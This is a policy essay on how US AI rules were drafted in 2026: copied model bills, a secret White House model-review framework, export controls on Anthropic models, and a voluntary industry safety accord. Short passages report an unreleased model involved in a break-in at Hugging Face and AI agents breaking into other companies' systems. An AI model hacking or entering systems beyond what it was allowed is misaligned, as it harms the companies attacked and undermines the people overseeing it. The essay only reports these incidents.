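Legislatures with long sessions, good pay and plenty of staff copied less. The predicted score for California, at the top of this scale, was about 21 points lower than for New Hampshire, at the bottom, on one index and 14 points lower on another. The score was about nine points higher when an interest group had circulated a model bill. Money for staff seemed to matter most, but that result did not hold up in a more robust version of the analysis, so Hansen and colleagues call it suggestive. A high score can also hide an important change. Oklahoma's law on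 deadly force in self-defence scored 88 against Florida's, even though Oklahoma had extended the protection to people at work.

Legislators who copy a model bill can copy its mistakes. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model. Copying may also make laws less effective more generally. Route Fifty (2022) reports later research by Jansa on vaping, bullying and organ donation laws, which found that more copying was associated with about 12% less success in achieving the law's aim. He thinks a copied law still gets a state most of the way to that aim.

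Frontier AI laws may not follow this pattern. *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures* (Hansen and Jansa, 2021) extended the earlier work to 18 policies and found that poorly resourced legislatures rewrote complex bills about as much as well-resourced ones. A lack of time also doesn't easily explain why New York replaced the wording of its own AI law with California's, since its legislature has no limit on its sessions and met on 458 days in 2009 and 2010. The governor's objections and the convenience of shared definitions are better explanations.

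Two states that both copy a lobby group's model bill will look as if they copied each other, unless the researcher includes the model bill in the comparison. Garrett and Jansa made this comparison for two issues and reported through the LSE (2015) that legislators tended to start from interest groups' model bills rather than from other states' laws.

The best-known count of bills copied from model legislation comes from a 2019 investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. The National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills* reports that the newspapers found at least 10,000 bills from 2010 to 2018 that were almost entirely copies, and that more than 2,100 of them became law. That is roughly a fifth, but judging whether copying helps a bill pass would require the success rate of similar bills that weren't copied. The Center's parallel analysis found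 tens of thousands of copied bills, so the total evidently depends on how one defines a copy.

Industry groups wrote some of these bills themselves. A trade group for car dealers wrote one that would let dealers keep selling used cars under recall if they disclosed the recall somewhere in the sales documents. When the Center's story was published, legislators in 11 states had introduced versions of the bill and two states had adopted one.

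### Citigroup's 70 lines

A federal bill, H.R. 992, would have relaxed part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform law. That part kept public support away from much of banks' trading in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other asset or price. In May 2013 the New York Times reporters Eric Lipton and Ben Protess reported that more than 70 of the 85 lines of the committee's bill reflected Citigroup's recommendations, and that two key paragraphs were nearly word for word the same as a draft from Citigroup and other large banks. *AFR in the News* (2013), from Americans for Financial Reform, a group that opposed the bill, quotes these findings. The committee approved the bill over the Treasury's objections, and the full House passed it that autumn, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) reported.

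The 70 lines reflected what Citigroup had recommended, but the bank may not have written all of them itself. The count is still much stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the reporters had the bank's draft and could compare it with the bill.

Congress enacted a version of the measure in December 2014 as part of a large spending bill, which members could reject only by risking a government shutdown. Citigroup could not have arranged that alone, since only congressional leaders could put the measure into the bill.

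### Motive and the missing alternative

A close match between two texts can show where a legislator's words came from but not why the legislator used them. One sponsor may share the firm's opinion, another may have no staff, and a third may want to please a donor, yet all three could file the same bill. Interviews provide limited evidence of motive. Reporters in the 2019 investigation talked to 44 legislators who had sponsored or signed on to model bills, and the Center for Public Integrity says most were upfront about where they got their inspiration. This suggests that copying isn't always secretive, but legislators who agree to an interview are probably more comfortable with what they did than those who don't.

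Matching text also doesn't show what would have passed otherwise. In the worked example, a law at 2 is two points stricter than no law and four points weaker than what the legislature would have written with time and a free hand. The firm's text is the same in both comparisons. Whether its draft made the public safer depends on which alternative was realistic, and counting matching words can't establish that.

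Text matching misses some kinds of influence. If a firm persuades legislators to delete an audit requirement, it leaves no words of its own in the bill. Hansen and colleagues removed all numbers from the bills before comparing them, so a cut in the maximum penalty like the one in SB 53 would hardly have changed the score. To find such influence, a researcher needs the successive drafts and a record of who asked for each change.

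## Drafting behind closed doors

The White House finished a framework for reviewing frontier models in August 2026 and did not publish it. Outsiders don't have the successive drafts or a record of who asked for each change. This is closed-door drafting, in which officials write rules only with invited parties and don't publish a draft or take public comment.

People who call such a process secret may mean any of three things:

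- **The room.** The public doesn't know who took part, or outsiders had no chance to.
- **The text.** The government won't release the rules, even after it has finished them.
- **The test criteria.** The government withholds the questions, scores or thresholds by which it judges a model.

A government can keep one part of the process secret without keeping the rest secret. For example, officials can meet companies in private and then publish what they agreed. Similarly, an exam board publishes its syllabus and its rules on cheating but keeps the questions secret until the day of the exam.

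### What the executive order makes secret

Executive Order 14409 is itself public. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days, until August 1, to do two jobs.

They first had to build a classified benchmarking process that measures models' cyber abilities and sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The White House text doesn't make clear whether that means choosing the threshold or deciding which models cross it. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reads it as giving the NSA a role in both. If so, nobody outside could catch the agency's mistakes, whether it held up a harmless model or missed a dangerous one.

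The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the trusted partners that get the model next. Under the order, this period ends when the partners get the model, not at public release, as press accounts often suggest. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

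The order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners beyond the general aims of secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists memo compares this with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a federal partnership with industry that began in 2021 without published membership criteria. Its first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, and a federal advisory committee later urged it to explain how others could join.

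Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without a statute anyway. The provision limits only what officials may read into section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also rules out any right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under the order itself if the voluntary review became compulsory.

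Only the benchmarking has to be classified. The order mentions nondisclosure to protect the models that developers hand over, but it neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework.

### From 90 days to 30

The White House had planned to sign a nearly identical order in late May and had invited leading AI executives to the ceremony. It cancelled the signing after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China. The version he signed on June 2 cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

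Outsiders can compare the two versions and see that the May text also barred mandatory licensing, so the lobbyists did not win that clause in the final week. The timing suggests that the lobbying shortened the review, although the president might have shortened it on his advisers' advice alone.

No such comparison is possible for the framework. In *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, Stan (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the government was negotiating with AI companies in early July over benchmarks, timelines and access to new models at home and abroad. Coleman (2026) reports in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were reviewing a draft by late July. The public record doesn't establish whether officials or the companies wrote the first version, so it isn't clear whether the framework is industry-drafted.

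### The framework of August 2026

On August 4, officials briefed invited companies at the White House. Axios' *Scoop* gives the fullest account, citing several people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither condition clearly. It also says it places no restrictions on open models after their release.

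During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Officials from across the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

The limit on employees could be the most important clause in the document. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes it to mean that a company's own staff would have to stop or reduce their use of the model while the government examined it. No state law requires this. An unreleased OpenAI model had been involved in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July, so use inside the developer was an urgent problem. But a review of nearly finished models begins after much of that internal use has happened.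 Without the text, it's impossible to tell how far the limit goes or who may waive it.

Reports differ on which companies attended. Nolan lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present and cites a source who says only a handful of companies attended. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, adds Microsoft and "a variety of smaller companies". Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, found that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. These reports are compatible if only a few smaller companies attended.

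Smaller and open-source developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Others told Nolan that exemption could help companies catch up by leaving them with fewer obstacles. Both effects are plausible, and developers of open models can't plan for either until they know what the exemption covers. The exemption also leaves out the Chinese open models that most worry US officials, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

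The other critics disagree about how much regulation they want. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies, objected that the public can't judge the benchmarks or see which firms shaped the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" and argued that the most important technology in the world should not have rules that are both secret and voluntary. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency in charge, "where it can be seen and questioned".

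Thierer would object to a licensing regime even if the government published its full text, and Trahan objects partly to which agency decides. McGuire and Ibrahim object more directly to the secrecy, and publishing the text would answer much of their criticism.

### What has come out since

On September 9, 28 organisations wrote to the president asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have good reason to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

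Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, had already sued to obtain the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework. It had requested them from four agencies on August 7 and filed the suit on September 1. The group's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) quotes an unnamed White House official who accepted that material could be unclassified but said that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official evidently did not see classification as the reason for withholding it.

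The White House science office then produced 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), they reveal little beyond the involvement of the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein. Trump reached an accord with six firms in September, but the framework was still unpublished on October 13. That day, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers and who has access to it among the things the public did not know.

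### How voluntary was it?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's lawyers. The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. According to a letter to the administration from five members of the U.S. Senate (2026), the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government reportedly acted after Amazon told officials how a user could get around the safeguards.

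Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds its legal basis novel and uncertain. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals of every country. Export rules also treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, yet someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy many of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. That argument is difficult under existing rules, which don't treat handing over a compiled program as releasing its source code, even though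 an expert may be able to reconstruct the code from it.

Commerce and Anthropic negotiated in private for 18 days. Some trusted partners got Mythos 5 back on June 26, and Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic agreed, among other things, to make Fable's safety filters block more cyber requests.

Also on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The government approved a broad launch on July 8, and the public got the model the next day. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the two episodes together as licensing in effect, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) largely agrees.

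The directive gave developers a stronger reason to accept government review. A developer that expects a sudden worldwide shutdown if it falls out with officials will agree to a review that it would otherwise refuse, just as a worse fallback makes a proposal easier to accept in Romer and Rosenthal's work on budget votes. The directive could not have punished Anthropic for refusing to join the framework, which did not exist until August. It also did not break the order's bar on licensing, because Commerce relied on export law and the order does not restrict such powers.

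OpenAI's behaviour two weeks later fits this explanation, but the company may also have shared the government's concern about cyberattacks, and one launch isn't enough evidence to tell the two explanations apart. Anthropic's case is also unusual, because the company was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. On this evidence, the arrangement was legally voluntary, but a leading developer had good reason to doubt that it could safely decline.

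### The case for secrecy

The White House did not answer Semafor's question about why it was keeping the framework private, so the case for doing so has to be reconstructed. The best version has four premises:

1. Published thresholds would help attackers, and would help developers who want to stay just below them.
2. Companies share more when they can do it in private.
3. A small private group can finish before the next models arrive.
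4. Negotiators compromise more easily when nobody is watching.

The first premise is right about test questions, because a developer that knew the exact cyber tasks could train a model to fail them, or fix those weaknesses and leave others alone. But the government need not hide the length of the review, the rules on access or the right of appeal, since none of these would help anybody break into a network. California already makes large developers publish their danger thresholds and lets them redact security-sensitive passages. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so even the classified part need not stay wholly inside government.

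Tests based on classified criteria can still have independent oversight. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have security clearances and don't depend on AI companies for money, should run the tests while the NSA keeps the final decision. It suggests a first-year budget of $30 million to $75 million. The public still wouldn't know the criteria but would have some assurance that the results were assessed properly.

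Companies probably share more in private, especially about failed tests and unfinished products, which is a reason to keep their submissions confidential but not the rules. Tax authorities, for example, keep individual returns confidential and publish the tax code. In this case, secrecy about the rules may even reduce what the government learns. Semafor reports concern in the industry that firms that weren't briefed won't volunteer for a review they know so little about.

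The agencies had 60 days in the summer of 2026, and several important models came out while they worked. Inviting public comments might well have taken months. But the need for speed became a weaker reason not to publish the framework on August 1, because posting a finished document takes minutes. The government could have applied the framework at once, invited comments and revised it later, as agencies sometimes do with urgent regulations.

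The theory behind the fourth premise comes from Stasavage's *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004). In his model, representatives bargain for constituents who aren't sure their representatives are on their side. When the constituents can watch, a representative has a reason to take a tough position just to look loyal, and the talks may collapse. In private, the representative can make a sensible concession but can also betray the constituents, who would find it harder to tell which had happened.

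Suppose an official thinks a 30-day review is enough and a developer would accept up to 45 days. In private, they can settle on 30. In public, the official may demand 90 to avoid looking too close to the industry, and the developer may abandon the talks. The private deal is better for everyone if the official's judgment is sound. But the deal would also be 30 days if the official chose that number because the developer had offered them a job, and the public would have no way to know why it was chosen.

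This supports private meetings more than a secret text. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 met behind closed doors, then published the result for the states to accept or reject. Publication brings back some of the pressure to posture, since constituents will judge the official by the outcome, but they don't judge every offer along the way. Closed bargaining also works best when people trust the person who bargains for them, and the administration's critics plainly don't. In the model, each side also has a representative, but as far as anyone can tell, small developers and independent researchers had nobody in the room whose job was to represent them.

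The four premises justify classified test questions, confidential submissions and some private meetings, but not withholding the finished rules, the names of the participants or the legal authority. The five senators asked for roughly this division in August, when they requested an unclassified reply to nine questions, with a classified annex if necessary. Their questions covered the standards for restricting a model, the role of outside experts and a company's chance to rebut the evidence against it.

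### Negotiated rulemaking

For decades, American agencies have had a more open way to bargain over rules. In ordinary rulemaking, an agency writes a proposal, publishes it and takes comments. In negotiated rulemaking, which Congress wrote into law in 1990, the agency first brings the affected groups together to work out the proposal.

The agency has to publish a notice that names the subject, the interests at stake and the people it proposes to represent them. Anyone who feels unrepresented has at least 30 days to object or apply for a seat. The committee normally has no more than 25 members, and its membership must be balanced and include at least one person from the agency. Its meetings are generally open to the public. Consensus means that every interest agrees, unless the members choose another definition. If the committee reaches consensus, the agency normally uses its text as the proposed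 rule, but still has to publish it for comment and can change it.

| Process | The room | The text | The test criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14409 | Partly known from press reports | Public | Classified benchmarks |
| August 2026 framework | Partly known from leaks | Withheld, though apparently unclassified | Classified benchmarks |
| Commerce directive, June 2026 | Commerce and Anthropic | Confidential until Bloomberg published it | None disclosed |
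| Negotiated rulemaking | Named in a public notice | Published as a proposal and as a final rule | Normally part of the published rule |

Supporters of negotiated rulemaking expected it to produce rules faster and with fewer lawsuits. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, tested this mainly on rules from the Environmental Protection Agency. The negotiated rules took almost as long as comparable conventional ones, close to three years on average. Opponents challenged six of the twelve negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for the agency's significant rules in general. Philip Harter, a lawyer who helped develop negotiated rulemaking, disputed how Coglianese measured the time and how much weight he gave to minor lawsuits. Even so, Coglianese's results make it hard to promise that negotiation will save time or prevent litigation.

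Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, drew on interviews with about 150 participants in eight negotiated and six conventional EPA rulemakings. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied with the process and the rule, and reported learning more from the process. This is evidence that people value helping to draft rules. It is weaker evidence that the rules were better for everyone else, because satisfied negotiators could have reached a deal that suited them at the public's expense. The EPA also chose which rules to negotiate, so the two groups of rules may not be comparable.

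Neither study compared open bargaining with secret bargaining, so neither can show how the 2026 framework would have turned out under a balanced committee. The administration had no legal duty to use one for a voluntary programme, and three years would have been far too long. A requirement for consensus would also have let a single open-source developer or large company block agreement. But the government could have borrowed the easier parts, such as public notice, named seats and publication of the proposal, without waiting for everybody to agree. European officials also negotiated their code of practice with companies, and they published the text.

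### Precedent in procedure and in substance

Closed drafting gives later officials an example of making rules by inviting the most important firms, settling the terms with them, and announcing that a framework exists. No court has to follow that example, and a future president could publish everything on the first day. But agencies tend to repeat what worked, and companies that saw one set of rules early will expect to see the next set early too.

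The reviews may do more to entrench the procedure. Each time officials examine a model, the developer learns what evidence satisfied them, how they interpreted "state-of-the-art" and which safeguards they asked it to add, none of which a newcomer learns. Over a few years, the invited companies could build a private set of precedents even if the written framework never changed. The senators raised a related problem when they asked how the government records the changes it asks companies to make to their models, including informal requests backed by the threat of export controls.

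The substance of the August framework can't become a precedent through direct copying, as California's definitions did when New York adopted their wording, because a legislature can't copy a text it hasn't seen. A bill could still adopt the framework's main features in new words, since reporters have made public the 30-day review, the logged access and the exemption for open models. The companies at the briefing can also tell a congressional committee which terms they found workable, and members who haven't read the framework will find it hard to question them. The coalition of 28 groups made a similar point when it argued that Congress needs the full document before it writes guardrails into law.

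A bad procedure can also produce good rules. If the leaks are accurate, the framework lets the government see a model before release and tightens security during the review, and none of the three state laws does either. Congress could reasonably adopt both ideas after an open debate. But it could also adopt the exemption for open models because the framework already includes it, without learning whether officials had a security reason for it or just wanted to avoid opposition.

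Federal guidance can substitute for California's incident-reporting standard, but state officials can't judge whether anything in the August framework qualifies until they have read it.

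## Voluntary commitments that delay or replace legislation

The White House published a one-page accord on AI safety eight weeks after officials briefed companies on the unpublished August framework. Six companies promised to check their own models and hire outside auditors. Senators were trying to pass AI bills at the time, so the accord could have been a first step towards a law or a way to avoid one.

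Pre-emptive self-regulation is a commitment firms make to reduce the chance of a stricter law. (The term is unrelated to the preemption of state laws.) Firms may also make such commitments for other reasons, such as preventing accidents or reassuring customers, and the public can benefit whatever the motive.

### When a promise costs less than a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models when an industry benefits from cutting pollution voluntarily to avoid regulation. The industry moves first and decides how much to cut. Consumers see the cut and decide whether to enter politics, which takes effort because they have to organise, follow the issue and lobby. The voluntary cut stands unless they enter, in which case both sides lobby and the government sets a compulsory standard.

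Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and winning it would cost 4. If the industry does nothing, the public campaigns and ends up with a net gain of 6. If the industry voluntarily provides protection worth 6, the public has no reason to campaign. It is as well off as it would have been with the law, and the industry has escaped both a stricter rule and its own lobbying costs. If *L* is the value of the law and *C* the cost of winning it, the voluntary protection *V* has to satisfy

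*V* ≥ *L* − *C*

The harder it is for the public to organise, the less the industry has to offer to avoid legislation. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public. If campaigning for it cost 9, voluntary protection worth 1 would be enough to prevent the campaign. If campaigning cost more than 10, the industry could safely do nothing.

Maxwell and colleagues describe conditions under which self-regulation benefits both sides, after counting the costs of influencing policy. In the example, the public gains only if the voluntary step does not weaken its prospects in a campaign. If the step instead persuades legislators that the problem is under control, the best law the public could still win might be worth only 7. The industry could then head off the campaign with protection worth 3, half of what the public would have had if the industry had done nothing.

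The industry in the model also cuts its pollution before anyone decides whether to campaign. A promise to act later is worth less to the public, which may give up campaigning and get nothing in return. If the firms break their word, the public can campaign again, but it will have lost the years in between.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory with American data on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Releases fell faster in states with more members. This is decent evidence that firms respond to pressure, but the pressure may not have been the threat of regulation. Members may also sue a local factory or complain to its managers, and either could lead to the same cuts. The data also can't show what law would have passed otherwise, so they don't establish whether the public was better off.

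Later promises can also turn out to be empty. American chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care programme after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental performance no faster than other firms, and may have improved more slowly. The paper suggests that the lack of penalties may have let poor performers join for the reputation.

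### One page and six companies

President Trump signed the accord, formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on September 29, 2026. So did Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, and senior executives of five AI developers: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). Microsoft and Amazon, which have both published safety policies, did not sign.

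The text starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". According to the extracts in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company then commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
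2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee this work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The mention of hacking reflects recent reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* recounts these reports.

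Each layer checks the one below it, and the chain ends at the company's own board. None of the four layers requires the company to tell the public or the government what the auditors find. The accord also has no danger threshold and no equivalent of the Seoul promise not to deploy a dangerous model. If a company's controls worked perfectly and revealed such a model, the company could still release it without breaking any of the four promises.

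The accord goes beyond existing law by including an outside audit and a board committee. California requires neither, and Illinois will not require audits until 2028.

Press accounts of the signing name who signed the accord but not who wrote it, so calling it industry-drafted would be premature.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but courts cannot enforce it. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but left out the Federal Trade Commission. That omission matters because the commission can take action against companies that deceive their customers, which may include a company that advertises a safety promise and then ignores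 it.

California's SB 53 could also make the promises enforceable. A large developer that wrote the four layers into its published safety framework would have to follow them or face a penalty, but the accord doesn't call for this.

### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force and which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

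| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

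The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The list also sets no date by which the controls must work or a company must repair a fault. The companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting date, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

A company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards, so the auditor may start with no standards to audit against. The standards are internal, which suggests that each company can write its own. The controls are supposed to monitor "critical areas", but the parties have not finished defining those, according to a Chinese account of the meeting, 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

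Even so, the deadlines make the accord easier to check. Before December, nobody could have said a signatory was late. From January 1, a reporter can ask each of the six for the name of its auditor. New laws in New York and Illinois take effect the same day, so the companies' legal duties will grow just as they start work under the accord. The deadlines don't settle whether an auditor can be independent when the company chooses and pays it.

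### A standards body of three companies

Three of the signatories, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, want to decide for themselves what counts as an adequate control. They plan to set up a body for AI safety standards without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The idea predates the accord's deadlines and did not come from the White House. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three were already talking when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

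Such a body could influence later law more than the accord itself. The accord is too short to copy, whereas a detailed standard would give auditors a checklist and legislators a text to refer to. Courts might also treat the standard as evidence of what a careful developer does.

A smaller developer such as Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, has reason to object to standards written by three larger rivals. A $5 million test is a small expense for Google but a serious one for a startup, and customers may come to demand certification even if no law requires it. The larger companies could answer that they understand the most capable models best and that a small group works faster. That argument is stronger for rules about dangers that only the largest models pose than for rules that would apply to every developer.

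The American nuclear industry created a body of this kind, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institute inspects its members' plants and compares their performance. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) credits it with real improvements in safety, partly because every owner knew that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. But peer pressure had limits. The institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until the federal regulator shut the plant down in 1987. The three AI companies may also fear a disaster at a rival, but their body would have no regulator to enforce its criticisms, and they compete with one another far more directly than the nuclear owners did.

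### A start, or a substitute

Two signatories, Zuckerberg and Amodei, called the accord "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Basu notes that the accord's vague reference to future "laws or regulations" keeps a tougher federal regime possible. Anthropic drafted a federal bill the same year, which is some independent evidence that Amodei meant what he said.

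The politicians present sounded less interested in a next step. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Basu thinks he treated the job as done.

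Outside observers were similarly divided. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path to a self-regulation standard, though one that leaves questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans. Pascal considered the accord inadequate even if it worked exactly as written, because the public would still bear the consequences of the companies' decisions.

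AI legislation was already struggling in Congress before the accord, so the accord may not be what stopped it. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported the same day that consensus was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation. On the morning of September 29, hours before the accord came out, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. Two days later, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, who vowed to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican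 objection*).

The accord therefore can't have caused the stall in the talks, and Trump's opposition probably delayed a federal law more than the companies' promises did. The weak threat from Congress also fits the accord's modest content. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, an industry has to offer very little when campaigning for a law is expensive and the outcome is uncertain. The companies may have had other pressures in mind, including state laws, lawsuits over the hacking incidents and the export controls that had taken two Anthropic models offline in June.

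The accord could still do more to delay a law in 2027 than it did in 2026. A legislator who opposes a bill can now argue that the companies have auditors and board committees and deserve time to show results. Opponents can keep making that argument indefinitely because the auditors have no deadline.

### The carmakers' 140 grams

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 g of CO₂ per km by 2008, about a quarter less than the 1995 average of about 186 g. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised the same for 2009. The EU wanted 120 g and hoped that taxes and fuel-economy labels would make up the difference. The Commission accepted the promise in place of a law, but said it would propose one if the carmakers missed the target or made too little progress.

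The plan went well at first, largely because more drivers bought diesels, but progress slowed as cars grew heavier. The companies had also made the promise collectively, so none had its own target and each could hope that the others would make the difficult cuts.

The EU collected emissions figures every year, and by February 2007 the Commission had concluded that the industry would miss the target. The 2008 average was about 154 g. In 2009 the EU adopted a binding target of 130 g for 2015, with a separate target for each manufacturer and a fine for every gram above it. The Commission had wanted the whole fleet to comply by 2012, but the carmakers again won a concession, and the final law phased the target in over the following three years.

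New cars reached about 127 g in 2013, two years early. The average had fallen by roughly 2.5 g a year between 1995 and 2008, and it fell by more than 5 g a year over the next five years. The law explains part of this faster fall, but a recession and new car taxes also pushed buyers towards smaller cars. These figures come from laboratory tests, and the International Council on Clean Transportation found that the gap between laboratory and road emissions widened from under 10% in 2001 to about 40% by the mid-2010s. The real improvement was therefore smaller under both the promise and the law.

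The voluntary period may have delayed binding rules by up to ten years, but nobody knows whether European governments would have passed a law in 1998.

### Genetically modified food

In May 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would treat most food from genetically modified plants like any other food. Developers would not need approval to sell it, but the FDA invited them to consult it first. In a consultation, the developer summarises its own safety tests and FDA scientists ask questions. If the answers satisfy them, the FDA sends a letter saying it has no further questions. The letter isn't an approval, and the developer remains legally responsible for the food.

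The industry had wanted the government involved. *Biotechnology Food*, a New York Times article by Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen (2001), reported that executives of the seed and chemical company Monsanto went to the White House in 1986 to ask for regulation because they thought it would reassure the public. The voluntary form also let the FDA adopt its 1992 policy without first taking public comment. A federal court ruled in 2000 that the agency had not needed to do so because the policy was not a binding rule.

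On January 18, 2001, two days before President Clinton left office, the FDA proposed to make the process compulsory. The rule would have required developers to notify the agency and submit their data at least 120 days before selling a new food. The FDA said it believed that every developer with such a food on the market had already consulted it. No later administration has finalised the rule.

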